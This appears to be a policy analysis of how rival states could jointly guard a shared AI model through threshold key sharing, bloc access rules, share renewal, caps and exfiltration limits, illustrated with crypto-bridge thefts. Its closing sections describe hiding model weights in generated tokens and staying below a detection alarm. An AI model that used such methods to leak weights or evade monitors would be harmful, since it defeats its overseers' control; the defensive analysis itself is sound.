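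The nuclear devices were built for a much easier task than an AI enclave's. Kütt and Glaser's version reduces each measurement to 12 totals and compares them with 12 others. If rivals could not agree on equipment for that in thirty years, a jointly trusted AI computer is unlikely to be ready soon after a treaty is signed. Governments might work faster if they wanted joint custody urgently, but they would then have less time for inspection.

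### Machines from different suppliers

The states could instead run the model on two machines, one with American chips and one with Chinese chips, and accept an answer only if both agree. Baker and colleagues suggest comparing devices from different suppliers to detect back doors whose makers did not coordinate. But each machine holds all the weights, so a back door in either one could be enough to steal them.

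The next table assumes that each supplier has an independent 5% chance of having planted a back door that can both steal weights and change answers. The risks it gives for a false answer are upper limits, because two compromised machines might not give the same false answer.

| Arrangement | Weights stolen | False answer accepted |
|---|---|---|
| One machine | 5% | 5% |
| Two complete copies, both must agree | 9.8% | 0.25% |
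| Three complete copies, two must agree | 14.3% | 0.7% |
| Three machines with shares of the weights, any two can rebuild them | 0.7% | 14.3% |

Extra copies of the weights make false answers less likely but theft more likely. Splitting the weights has the opposite effect, because one dishonest machine can spoil a joint calculation unless the protocol detects cheating. No arrangement in the table minimizes both risks. If one factory made all the chips and had a 1% chance of altering them, none of these risks could be below 1%.

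Two complete copies would at least double the hardware cost, and somebody would have to adapt the program to each type of chip. Small differences in arithmetic can also lead to differently worded answers from machines that nobody has tampered with, so verdicts of "compliant" or "not compliant" are easier to compare than long reports. Because both machines would receive the same model and evidence, comparing their answers could not reveal a flaw in the model or the evidence.

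A state could also check results by imitating a foreign chip on hardware it trusts. One expert interviewed by Baker and colleagues estimated that this would take about 10,000 times as much computation. If a token normally takes 30 milliseconds, an imitation 10,000 times slower would take five minutes per token, or about three and a half days for an answer of 1,000 tokens. A state might accept that delay for an occasional check of a short answer.

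In the second custody design, each state computes with its shares on its own hardware, so the states don't need a machine they all trust, but this is far slower. The states would also need compatible software, and if they used the same library, a flaw like THORChain's could leak every state's shares. States without their own chip industry might still have to buy their machines from the same foreign suppliers.

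For now, the states could use a jointly inspected enclave for routine work and repeat a random sample of its verdicts with the slower method. If the enclave gave only one false verdict, about a violation by its host, the sample would probably miss it. The states could reduce that risk by repeating every verdict on the host, as long as the evidence was short enough for the slower method to process.

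## Allied states that act as one shareholder

States can also combine their shares by agreement, under pressure or through a proxy, without anyone breaking in. Allies that reliably act together amount to one shareholder with several shares, even if each guards its own share perfectly and buys its equipment from a different supplier.

### Nine states in three groups

Suppose nine states hold shares of a model's key and any five may act. Four belong to bloc A, three to bloc B, and two are non-aligned. If bloc A acts as one, it needs only one of the other five states. Sky Mavis was in the same position at Ronin, with four of nine keys and a threshold of five. If each of the other five states independently has an illustrative 10% chance of giving in to pressure or accepting an attractive offer, the chance that at least one does is 41%.

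The fifth state could supply its share without approving the particular use. It might be short of technical staff and let bloc A's operations centre answer requests on its behalf for three months. That proxy would supply the fifth share, and it could stay in force after it was no longer needed if nobody withdrew it, as the Axie DAO's permission did. Committees often use proxies. At a board meeting of the International Association for Cryptologic Research in June 2025, one member held the proxies of two colleagues, according to the minutes (IACR, 2025).

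Ending a proxy is harder than granting one, because a state that gives bloc A a copy of its share can never be sure of getting every copy back. It is safer for the state to keep the share and answer bloc A's requests, which it can stop doing at any time. Simmons's *Prepositioned Shared Secret and/or Shared Control Schemes* considers a military version of the problem. A commander gives 12 officers at a missile battery private codes that are useless even if all 12 pool them. During an alert, the commander sends one more piece of information, after which any two officers can launch. To revoke that power, the commander must change both the extra piece and the launch code, even if nobody used them. The equivalent for a model would be to re-encrypt the weights after every proxy, though this would not protect old copies of the file.

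Forethought's 6-of-9 plan for an allied AI project also leaves one group one share short of the threshold. Five of the nine founding countries, the United States and four English-speaking allies, make up the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, so they would need only one of the other four to join them. The rule's power to restrain the United States therefore depends on how often its closest intelligence partners would refuse an American request.

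### The freezing of Russia's reserves

Before 2022, Russia's central bank kept reserves in several Western countries and Japan, which gave it some protection if Russia quarrelled with one government. But within days of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022, the EU blocked transactions with the reserves in its member states, and the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Japan, Australia and Switzerland took similar measures (Caprile, Peters and Melo Almeida, *Confiscation of immobilised Russian sovereign assets*, 2025). Russia lost access to holdings in many places at once because of a single event.

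Al Jazeera's *Which countries, besides Russia, have assets frozen by the EU?* (2025) puts the total at more than €289.5 billion and gives these amounts:

| Country | Frozen Russian assets, € billion | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Belgium | 180 | 62% |
| Japan | 28 | 10% |
| United Kingdom | 27 | 9% |
| France | 19 | 7% |
| Canada | 15.1 | 5% |
| Luxembourg | 10 | 3% |
| Switzerland | 6.2 | 2% |

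Few of these figures are official. Belgium's finance ministry confirmed €193 billion in immobilised transactions, mainly the central bank's, according to The Brussels Times' *Over €250 billion of Russian assets frozen in Belgium*. Luxembourg's €10 billion is a cautious choice from estimates of several billion to about 20 billion. Novinite's *Belgium Stands Alone as Other Nations Stay Silent on Russia’s Frozen Assets* reports that most of the nine other governments Euronews asked avoided giving precise amounts. The list also doesn't fully show who controls the money. Zelikow (2024) argues that the United States had become a partner custodian of sanctioned funds, and that at least eight other countries held such funds alone or jointly.

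Seven of Forethought's nine proposed founders took part in the freeze, either directly or as EU members, and six would be enough to decrypt its model. Switzerland, which belongs to no military alliance, also took part. It would probably count as non-aligned in the nine-state example, where bloc A needs only one non-aligned state to reach the threshold.

The same governments then disagreed for years about spending the money. In October 2024 the G7 countries agreed to lend Ukraine $50 billion and repay the loans from the frozen assets' revenues, leaving the assets alone. British, Polish, Nordic and Baltic leaders were willing to consider confiscation, while Belgium, France, Luxembourg and Germany opposed it. In December 2025 Japan refused to join a European plan for a larger loan based on the assets, according to bne IntelliNews' *Belgium, France, UK accused of holding back profits from frozen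 Russian assets*.

Much of the disagreement was about who would bear the risk, which Balliauw (2026) identifies as a fundamental question. Most of the money was at Euroclear, a securities depository in Brussels. Russia's central bank sued Euroclear in Moscow for 18.2 trillion roubles, or $229 billion (The Moscow Times, 2025). A government with little Russian money in its banks could support confiscation without facing a claim of that size.

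Freezing the reserves was reversible, and each government could do it under its own law. Confiscation would have been much harder to undo and would have exposed Belgium more than its partners. If the same holds for a shared model, allies will agree more readily to run it than to release its decrypted weights. This is only one case, though, and the states involved faced a common adversary.

### Secret cooperation and broken alliances

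Allies can also cooperate without an auditor's knowledge, as the American and West German intelligence agencies did when they secretly owned Crypto AG. Most intelligence sharing involves less close cooperation. According to a speaker recorded by openparliament.ca, Canada's agreements can try to stop a foreign government from passing Canadian information to a third country. If that government does so anyway, Canada can only share less in future or respond through diplomatic channels. A state that lent its key share to an ally would have no stronger remedy if the ally passed it on.

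Alliances can change while a key is still in use. China and the Soviet Union signed an alliance in 1950 and fought over their border in 1969. A change of government alone can shift a country's position. Caprile and colleagues describe the US position on confiscation as unclear under the new administration, after open support under the previous one.

It is therefore prudent to count each alliance as one shareholder when estimating how easily states could misuse the model. But an estimate of whether enough states will be available should not rely on allies to stand in for one another.

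### An access rule that names the blocs

Rollup councils cap the number of seats an organisation can hold. Such a cap is hard to apply to an alliance, because each member is a sovereign state that expects its own share. The states can instead specify which combinations of shareholders may act.

Ito, Saito and Nishizeki introduced such general access rules in 1987. Their 1993 article, *Multiple assignment scheme for sharing secret*, defines a rule by listing every group that can recover the secret. If a group is on the list, every larger group that contains it must be on the list too. They proved that a dealer can implement any such list by giving some people more than one share.

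For the nine states, a suitable rule would require two members of bloc A, two members of bloc B and one non-aligned state. Benaloh and Leichter (1990), in *Generalized Secret Sharing and Monotone Functions*, give a simple way to build it. Suppose the key is the number 7 from the earlier example, again with arithmetic modulo 11:

1. The dealer divides the key into three parts that add up to it. Two are random, say 4 and 9, and the third has to be 5, because 4 + 9 + 5 = 18, which leaves 7.
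2. Bloc A's part is 4. The dealer shares it along the line 4 + 3x, so the four members receive 7, 10, 2 and 5, and any two of them can recover the 4.
3. Bloc B's part is 9. The dealer shares it along the line 9 + 6x, so the three members receive 4, 10 and 5, and any two of them can recover the 9.
4. Each non-aligned state receives the third part, 5.

All three parts are needed to recover the key, and any two reveal nothing about it. Each state still stores only one number, no longer than the key.

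Five states can still be enough, but only 36 of the 126 possible groups of five satisfy the rule. Benaloh and Leichter describe the original method of Ito and colleagues as dividing the secret separately for each group that may act. Doing this for the 36 groups would take 180 shares, while the scheme here uses nine.

Giving some states extra shares under a plain threshold cannot produce the same rule. Take two groups that may both act:

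- A1, A2, B1, B2 and N1
- A3, A4, B1, B3 and N2

Each group has enough shares to meet the threshold. If the first group exchanges B2 for the second group's A3, their combined number of shares stays the same, so at least one group must still meet the threshold. But the first group now has only one member of bloc B, and the second has only one member of bloc A, so the rule should stop both. Benaloh and Leichter used a similar argument to show that no threshold can express the rule "A with B, or C with D".

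Simmons, who worked at Sandia, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, saw the same need in treaties. He wrote that no party to a treaty can substitute for another. This differs from a bank where two vice-presidents or three senior tellers can approve a transfer, because there a vice-president can take the place of a teller.

The bloc rule fixes each state's group when the dealer splits the key. If a member of bloc B later changes sides, its share still counts only towards bloc B's part. Bloc A would have to win over two members of bloc B and one non-aligned state to act alone, whereas any one state would be enough under the 5-of-9 rule. The states could split the key again after a realignment, but those that benefited from the change would have a reason to refuse.

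### What the bloc rule costs

Suppose each state is independently available 95% of the time. Bloc A then has fewer than two members available 0.05% of the time, and bloc B has fewer than two available 0.73% of the time. Both non-aligned states are absent 0.25% of the time. Any one of these shortfalls prevents the states from acting, so they cannot act 1.0% of the time, about 300 times the 0.0033% under a plain 5-of-9 rule.

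The next table compares the bloc rule with plain thresholds. The second column assumes that bloc A is united and that each of the other five states independently has a 10% chance of giving in to it.

| Rule | Chance that bloc A gets enough help | Chance that too few states are available | Fewest states that can block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any 5 of 9 | 41% | 0.0033% | 5 |
| Any 7 of 9 | 0.9% | 0.8% | 3 |
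| Any 8 of 9 | 0.05% | 7.1% | 2 |
| Two from A, two from B, one non-aligned | 0.5% | 1.0% | 2 |

A 7-of-9 rule does nearly as well as the bloc rule in these two calculations, and it is easier to explain and set up. But blocs A and B have seven members between them, so under that rule they could make a deal and ignore the non-aligned states. The lowest plain threshold that always requires a non-aligned state is 8-of-9, which is seven times as likely as the bloc rule to leave the states unable to act. If bloc A is the only worry, 7-of-9 is probably the better choice. The bloc rule is worth the extra complexity if the smaller states also fear a deal between the two blocs.

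The 1.0% failure rate covers only accidents and ordinary absences. When bloc B decides to refuse, it withholds three shares together. If it refuses one request in five, the bloc rule fails about 21% of the time. Under a 5-of-9 rule, the other six states could usually go ahead, and the failure rate would be about 0.7%.

Any group of states that can block can also delete the model by erasing its shares. Under the bloc rule, any two members of bloc B could do this, and so could the two non-aligned states. Under a plain 5-of-9 rule, it would take five states.

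### When the blocs compute together

The second custody design, in which the states compute on shares of the weights and never assemble them, has an additional limit. Martin Hirt and Ueli Maurer showed in 1997 which coalitions such a computation can withstand, and *General Adversaries in Unconditional Multi-party Computation*, by Fitzi, Hirt and Maurer, restates and extends the result. The designer first lists every coalition whose members might work together against the rest. If the members of a coalition follow the protocol but pool what they see, secure computation of any function is possible only when no two listed coalitions together include every participant. If the members may also cheat, it is possible only when no three listed coalitions together include every participant.

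In the example, the list might contain bloc A, bloc B and the non-aligned pair. No two of these groups together include all nine states, so the computation can keep its secrets from each group. All three together include every state, so the method cannot withstand cheating with complete certainty. It can still withstand cheating if the states accept a tiny chance of error and have a broadcast channel, which guarantees that everyone receives the same message.

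Two groups working together are a more serious problem. Under the bloc rule for the key, bloc A and both non-aligned states still could not rebuild the weights. But a designer who added that coalition of six to the list would have to remove bloc B, because the coalition and bloc B together include all nine states. The computation would then be secure only if bloc B's members did not pool their information. These limits apply to protocols that remain secure however much computing power an attacker has. Protocols that rely on some calculations being too hard for an attacker can withstand larger coalitions.

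### The election that nobody could count

In 2025, requiring every share caused problems for the IACR, the cryptographers' association whose board uses proxies. Its members voted online from 13 October to 14 November for four officers and three directors, according to IACR (2025). Three trustees each held part of the key needed to decrypt the result, and all three had to take part. The association had chosen this rule so that no two trustees could collude to read people's votes or determine the outcome.

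One trustee, Moti Yung, lost his part of the decryption key. The IACR called this "an honest but unfortunate human mistake" in an announcement quoted in Schneier's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* (2025). Nobody could recover the result, so the IACR reran the election with a 2-of-3 rule. heise online's *WTF* reports that Yung resigned as a trustee and that the IACR promised a clear procedure for managing keys.

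If each trustee independently has a 5% chance of losing a key, a 3-of-3 rule fails 14% of the time and a 2-of-3 rule 0.7%. But the new 2-of-3 rule lets two colluding trustees decrypt the result, which the old 3-of-3 rule was meant to prevent. A reader commenting on Schneier's post suggested having five trustees, any three of whom could decrypt the result. Two colluding trustees would then still be one share short, and the chance of failure would drop to about 0.1%.

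An alliance cannot recruit new member states for this purpose, but each state can divide its share among several officials. Simmons describes national control teams of two people, neither of whom can act for their country alone. If a state has three officials, any two of whom can act for it, and each has the same 5% chance of being unavailable, the state's chance of being unavailable falls from 5% to 0.7%. The bloc rule's chance of failure then falls from 1.0% to about 0.02%. This would remove most of the risk of accidental failure, but it would not help if a government refuses to cooperate.

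The association could also repeat its vote within weeks, but states that lost the key to their only copy of a model would have to train a new one.

### Vetoes in a crisis

A model that two states can disable may seem useless in a crisis, when governments have little time to negotiate and good reason to distrust each other. This objection is strongest when the model is needed within hours, for example to identify an attack on several countries' power grids. Bloc B might refuse to let the model run because it was responsible for the attack or wanted a concession on something else. Governments that expect to need such help quickly would be wise to keep a model of their own.

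A veto does less damage to a treaty inspector's work, because a refusal is informative. The treaty could release the other states from the limits on training if a bloc blocks an inspection. Bloc B could then hide its records only by giving up the treaty's protection. However, it might have an innocent reason to refuse, such as a suspected leak from the enclave, and the other states would have to decide whether to believe it.

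Major states may not agree to share a model without vetoes. Aarne and Petrie expect these states to insist on a veto over the rules for AI chips, and the states would probably want one over a shared model too. If so, the alternative to a shared model that bloc B can block is a separate model for each bloc, which the other bloc could not control.

States also don't always use a veto when they have one. The EU's freeze on Russia's reserves needed unanimous renewal every six months, so any one member state could have ended it. None did in more than three years, although several opposed confiscation. Even so, in December 2025 the EU agreed to freeze the assets indefinitely so that the freeze would no longer depend on unanimity.

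The states could also agree on an override. The United Nations' Uniting for Peace procedure lets the General Assembly take over when the Security Council fails in its duty to maintain peace. A key can have a similar fallback if the dealer divides it a second time, so that all six states outside bloc B can together recover it without bloc B. In the earlier calculation, bloc A's chance of getting enough help would rise from 0.5% to 1.5%, because winning over both non-aligned states would now be sufficient. The fallback would work only if all six states agreed. Caprile and colleagues thought it unlikely that two-thirds of UN members would support using the General Assembly's procedure to confiscate Russia's reserves.

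## Safeguards that still work when shareholders are linked

An access rule that names the blocs guards against alliances its designers know about, but it can miss others, because governments cooperate in secret and suppliers depend on other suppliers. Shareholders can search for such links before an attacker finds them and limit what anyone can do with k shares.

### Permissions that end by themselves

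Sky Mavis could still obtain the Axie DAO's signature in March 2022, about three months after their arrangement had ended. If the DAO's validator had accepted Sky Mavis's permission for only 30 days at a time, it would have lapsed by the end of January.

When one shareholder lends another its signing authority, the machine that signs has to enforce the expiry date. An intruder who controls the borrower's network can ignore a date that is set only in a written agreement or in the borrower's own software. When states share a model, an enclave can hold the key and erase it unless k states renew their consent, but the host state must not be able to set back the enclave's clock.

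A revocation test checks that a permission has ended by having the former user send a harmless request that should fail. In January 2022, Sky Mavis could have used its gas-free node to request the DAO's signature on a one-dollar withdrawal, and a valid signature would have shown that the permission was still active. Repeating the test monthly would also catch a permission that a software update had restored. The test covers only permissions that somebody remembers, while an expiry date also ends forgotten ones. Neither safeguard stops an intruder who gets in while the permission is in force.

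Keys should also expire. In *Emergency rotation of compromised Chorus One oracle*, the operator of a service that supplies data to a blockchain explained that it had generated its stolen key in 2021 and had since changed its team, infrastructure and policies. The operator had not yet found the cause of the leak, so the key's age may have played no part. But a maximum age would have made the operator replace the key under its newer policies.

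### A register of shared dependences

A register lists what each share depends on, so that someone can compare the entries. Suppose five states hold shares under a 3-of-5 rule and report the following:

| State | Security module | Signing library | Who installs updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Maker 1 | X, version 2.1 | Own staff |
| B | Maker 1 | X, version 2.1 | Contractor P |
| C | Maker 2 | X, version 2.0 | Contractor P |
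| D | Maker 3 | Y, version 5.4 | Own staff |
| E | Maker 2 | Y, version 5.4 | Contractor P |

No maker supplies more than two states, but contractor P can install software in three, so the effective threshold is 1: compromising P could be enough. Three states also use library X. A flaw found only in version 2.1 would expose two shares, and an older flaw shared by all the installed versions would expose three. State C cannot solve this by switching to library Y, because three states would then use Y. With five states and only two libraries, at least three states always share one, so the states need a third library.

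Version numbers let the shareholders react quickly to a newly published flaw. On 29 April 2026 researchers disclosed a flaw in the kernel, or core, of the Linux operating system. Flashbots, which provides infrastructure for Ethereum traders, identified the affected machines the next day, paused the data it was sending them, and rebuilt their software, according to its *Flashbox Incident Report* (2026). At Chainflip that June, a customer's swap went to the wrong address because one node was still running a version without a fix released weeks earlier.

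According to Blockworks, the weaknesses behind the THORChain theft were listed in the public catalogue of software flaws. But THORChain maintained its own copy of Binance's library, so a register that recorded only "latest version" would have shown nothing wrong. The register has to record where the code came from and which of the original's fixes it lacks. Even that would have helped only if an outsider had read it and disagreed with THORChain's team, which had reviewed the weaknesses and judged them harmless.

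Outsiders also have to check the register's entries, since Multichain's team could have listed several operators in good faith. An inspector could ask each operator to change a server's password and then see whether anyone else can still get in. Even a checked register won't reveal flaws that nobody has discovered or owners who conceal themselves, as the CIA and BND did at Crypto AG.

### Does a register give attackers a map?

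A complete register of administrators and suppliers would save an attacker a lot of work. Whoever robbed Harmony's bridge studied it for at least three weeks first, and Binance's attackers spent months learning who worked on its wallets. Such a register would have given them much of that information within hours.

Those attackers succeeded without a list, though, and several of the victims seem not to have understood their own connections. Secrecy may therefore hide links from the owners better than from thieves. This evidence is weak, because records of thefts omit attackers who gave up for lack of information.

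Confidential inspection keeps most of the benefit. A few inspectors could read the entries on a computer with no network connection, privately tell the affected states about any link that reaches k shares, and publish only the effective threshold after the states had repaired the link. But the inspectors would then know the whole map of links, and rival states might not agree on whom to trust with it.

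The states could avoid a central register by counting in secret. Suppose three states want to know how many of them use library X. Each answers 1 for yes or 0 for no and splits its answer into three random parts that add up to it, again modulo 11:

- State A uses the library and splits 1 into 4, 9 and 10.
- State B does not, and splits 0 into 6, 2 and 3.
- State C does, and splits 1 into 5, 5 and 2.

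Each state receives one part of every answer and adds up the parts it receives. The totals are 4, 5 and 4, which add up to 13 and leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 11. All three states learn that two of them use the library, but B cannot tell from the totals how A and C answered, beyond what the count implies. In this example, B knows its own answer was 0, so it can infer that A and C both use the library. Secrecy therefore needs more states or a protocol that reveals only whether the count has reached k. That protocol would be more complicated, but it would take trivial computation compared with running a language model on shares. A state could still lie, so inspectors would need to verify some answers on site. The states can also count only the products they have thought to list.

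### Exercises that start from one dependence

For a threshold scheme, it is more useful to give a security team one foothold in the organisation and count how many shares it can reach than to test whether it can break in, as security tests usually do. The custodians place a harmless marker file beside each share, so the team can prove access without touching the share. At Ronin, a team that started from one employee's account at Sky Mavis might have collected four markers and then looked for a fifth.

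Finding a new flaw in a shared library could cost more than the whole exercise. The organisers can instead give the team control of a test copy of every machine that runs the library. If the team then reaches k markers, the scheme depends on that library having no serious flaw.

Rival states would be very unlikely to let each other's hackers into their real key systems. They could build replicas and exchange observers, but a replica omits the informal arrangements that matter most, such as a colleague covering for an absent administrator. The exercise is most useful when the hackers break in, because a failed attempt is weak evidence of security when a real attacker may have more time.

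### Renewing the shares

Exercises and registers will not reveal every theft, so the holders should also renew their shares from time to time. In Shamir's scheme, the dealer renews them. *Proactive Secret Sharing* (Herzberg, Jarecki and colleagues, 1995) describes how the holders can do it themselves, without reassembling the secret.

In the earlier example, the line 7 + 3x hides the secret 7 and gives the shares 10, 2 and 5, with all arithmetic modulo 11. To change the shares, each of the three holders picks a random line that equals zero at x = 0 and sends the other two its values at their positions. If the slopes are 1, 5 and 9, they add up to 15, or 4 modulo 11. The first holder therefore adds 4 to its share, the second adds 8, and the third adds 12, or 1 modulo 11. The new shares are 3, 10 and 6, which lie on the line 7 + 7x, so the secret is still 7. A thief who combined the first holder's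 old share of 10 with the second holder's new share of 10 would get a flat line and the wrong secret, 10.

If shares are renewed weekly, an attacker has one week to collect k of them, rather than the five years the secret has to last. The scheme of Herzberg and colleagues requires that holders erase their old shares, that somebody can remove an intruder from a machine, and that an attacker controls fewer than half of the holders in any period. A break-in during a renewal counts towards the periods before and after it. *Brief Announcement* (Dolev, ElDefrawy and colleagues, 2016) covers the case of a dishonest majority, which matters if one bloc and its partners outnumber the remaining states.

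The THORChain theft shows where renewing shares might help. The attacker spoiled 864 signing attempts over two and a half days, and THORChain says the key could be recovered only from fragments gathered over time and across enough validators. If the validators had renewed their shares every 12 hours and the attacker had still needed as many attempts, the attacker would have had to spoil about 72 an hour instead of 14, which would have been harder to overlook.

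Chainflip went further and replaced the whole key every three days. The Block reports that the last change came about two and a half days before the theft. But the attacker apparently used one flaw to copy shares from many machines, and could have reused it after every change until someone fixed it. If the copying took minutes, even an hourly change would have left enough time.

The new key also did not protect coins that the old one still controlled. The blockchain data firm Bitquery saw Chainflip change its key about an hour and 45 minutes after the Ethereum theft. About two and a half hours later, the thief stole bitcoin a second time, from an older vault address whose key they presumably still had. Changing the key likewise does not protect old copies of an encrypted model.

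### Delays, caps and automatic halts

Once a thief has k shares, a limit works only if those shares cannot override it. Chainflip's pause stopped its validators, but the thief was signing without them. A vault on Ethereum can enforce its own limits because the program that holds the coins can reject a request even if its signature is valid.

Such a program might have saved part of Chainflip's money. According to The Block, Chainflip lost the bitcoin about 30 minutes before it lost the $4.86 million in the Ethereum vault. Coinzeitung reports that the first loss produced a warning, but it did not yet escalate automatically. That warning could have triggered a pause in the Ethereum vault.

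The vault could also have checked that serial numbers were in order. Bitquery found that the number on the Ethereum theft was the only one out of sequence among 299,677 signatures since 2023. This check would have blocked the withdrawal, but a thief who knew the rule could have used the next number.

A daily cap limits the loss to the cap multiplied by the number of days before someone notices. Ronin's later limit of $50 million a day would have let out $300 million, more than half of what the thieves took, in the six days before the theft was discovered. Discovery within a day would have kept the loss to about $50 million. The cap must apply to each day's total withdrawals, because a thief can split one large withdrawal into many small ones.

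A delay must apply to every way of withdrawing funds. Protos' *How 4,000 BTC walked out of Blockstream's Liquid Network* describes an emergency procedure that let two of three backup keys release Liquid's bitcoin after a wait of 8,064 blocks, or roughly 56 days. The attacker used an ordinary withdrawal, which had no such wait. Protos also reports that one member of Liquid's federation, Mempool.space, rejected the block containing the withdrawal, while Blockstream accepted it. A rule that held large withdrawals whenever members disagreed could have stopped the theft. OpenZeppelin repeats similar advice for bridges, which is to treat any mismatch between data sources as a possible attack.

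People hesitate to use a halt that stops everything, so they may use a narrower one sooner. On 16 April 2026 Money On Chain, a service that issues coins backed by bitcoin, found a critical flaw in the system that supplied its data. Money On Chain's *Panic Button Activation Incident Report* (2026) says the resulting halt stopped only the creation and redemption of two coins, and customers could still transfer them and trade them elsewhere. Nobody had exploited the flaw or lost money.

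Attackers can also trigger an automatic halt deliberately to stop the service, so somebody must be able to lift the halt. If the same k shares can lift it, a thief who holds them can too, so lifting a halt should require either a fixed wait or approval from a separate group.

For a shared model, the states could require a week's notice before any change to the program and cap the number of runs per day. These rules would bind k shareholders only if hardware outside their control enforced them.

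### How long a terabyte takes to leave

A model's size gives its owners a form of protection that a key lacks. One terabyte is a million megabytes, so at one megabyte a second it takes a million seconds, or about 11.6 days, to leave a building. If someone notices the traffic on the third day, three-quarters of the model is still inside. The calculation changes if the thief shrinks the file or finds more ways out:

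| Method | Time to remove a one-terabyte model |
|---|---|
| One route at 1 megabyte a second | 11.6 days |
| Ten such routes | 28 hours |
| One route, file compressed 16 times | 17 hours |
| One route, file compressed 100 times | 2.8 hours |
| Ten routes, file compressed 100 times | 17 minutes |
| Carrying out the disks | The time it takes to leave the building |

The compression figures come from Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*. Companies compress models in ways that keep them efficient to run, but a thief can accept a damaged model and repair it with further training. A model with 1.5 billion weights lost only 1.6 points on a general-knowledge test after about 16-fold compression and retraining on a billion tokens, roughly 0.01% of its original training data. The evidence for compression of 100-fold or more is thinner, because some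 of it comes from measuring how closely a larger model's compressed weights matched the originals, without testing the model's answers.

The owners therefore need one limit on data leaving the whole site, based on the compressed size of the weights. At one megabyte a day, even a file compressed 100 times would take 27 years to send out. A treaty inspector that produces short verdicts could work within that limit, but a public chatbot could not. Brown and colleagues also assume that the thief cannot carry out a drive, so the site needs guards at the door as well as a limit on the cable.

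### Weights hidden in the answers

A thief inside the server can also hide the weights in the model's answers. A language model calculates probabilities for the next token and then picks one using random numbers, which a computer generates from a starting value called a seed. The thief can instead choose plausible tokens that encode data in text that reads normally.

Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, propose rerunning the model on a second, trusted server with the same prompt and seed. The tokens should match, apart from occasional differences due to rounding. In tests on a model with 30 billion weights, this left a thief able to hide data in less than 0.5% of the traffic. Rinberg and colleagues estimate that stealing a one-terabyte model would then take more than 200 days instead of about one. If the thief first compressed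 the file to a sixteenth of its size, 200 days would shrink to under 13.

A slow thief can avoid triggering an alarm that checks each token separately. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) describes an alarm that adds up evidence across many answers, with less than a 1% chance of ever going off by mistake under normal conditions. On four models, this alarm caught a thief who did not know the seed after a median of 6 to 14 answers.

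A thief who knew the seed could alter only the tokens that were nearly tied, where honest servers also disagree. On one model, this attack leaked about 0.03 bits per token over 250 answers without setting off the alarm. At that rate, a two-terabyte model that wrote a billion tokens a day would take about 1,440 years to leak, or 90 if the thief compressed it 16-fold. A 32-byte key would leak in only about 8,400 tokens. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues acknowledge that small secrets can still leak at low rates, which is another reason to erase the key once the enclave has decrypted the weights.

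RAND's framework for protecting weights, which Rinberg and colleagues summarise, has five security levels. Level 1 should stop amateurs, level 3 should stop criminal syndicates and insiders, and level 5 should stop most of the highest-priority operations by the most capable states. Rinberg and colleagues aim mainly to move a company from level 3 to level 4. Rival states would need level 5 from the start, because the shareholders would themselves be highly capable states and one of them might own the building.

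### When k states are willing

Detection works against an outsider only while someone honest controls the alarm. If the states that want the weights also run the trusted server, they can ignore the alarm or disable it. The other states then need their own alarm, but a server that repeats the calculation must also hold the weights. If five states each ran one, a thief could target six copies of the model, including the one on the trusted server, instead of one.

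The states could instead guard one such server together and have it send each of them a signed message every minute while it finds nothing wrong. They would treat silence as an alarm, so cutting the cable would not help a thief. The host's engineers could cause false alarms by cutting the cable, but the other states would know they needed to visit.

None of this detects k states that already have the encrypted file, because they can send their shares to their own machine and decrypt the model there without causing unusual traffic from the shared site. To prevent that, the states would have to keep even the encrypted file inside the guarded building. The k willing states would then have to get two terabytes past the other states' limiters on the outgoing cable. But without copies elsewhere, a fire could destroy the model. A second site under the same joint guard would reduce that risk, though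 the states would then have another building to defend.

If the host state expelled the foreign guards and seized the machine, the limiters would become irrelevant. The excluded states would know what had happened and could respond under the treaty, but they could not recover the weights.

After a theft, a hidden mark in the weights might identify the source of the leak. Brown and colleagues embedded a 128-bit code that could record when and where a copy was in use, and they could still read it without errors after further training. They did not test whether someone could deliberately remove the mark. Also, if states used the stolen model only in private, nobody else could examine it.
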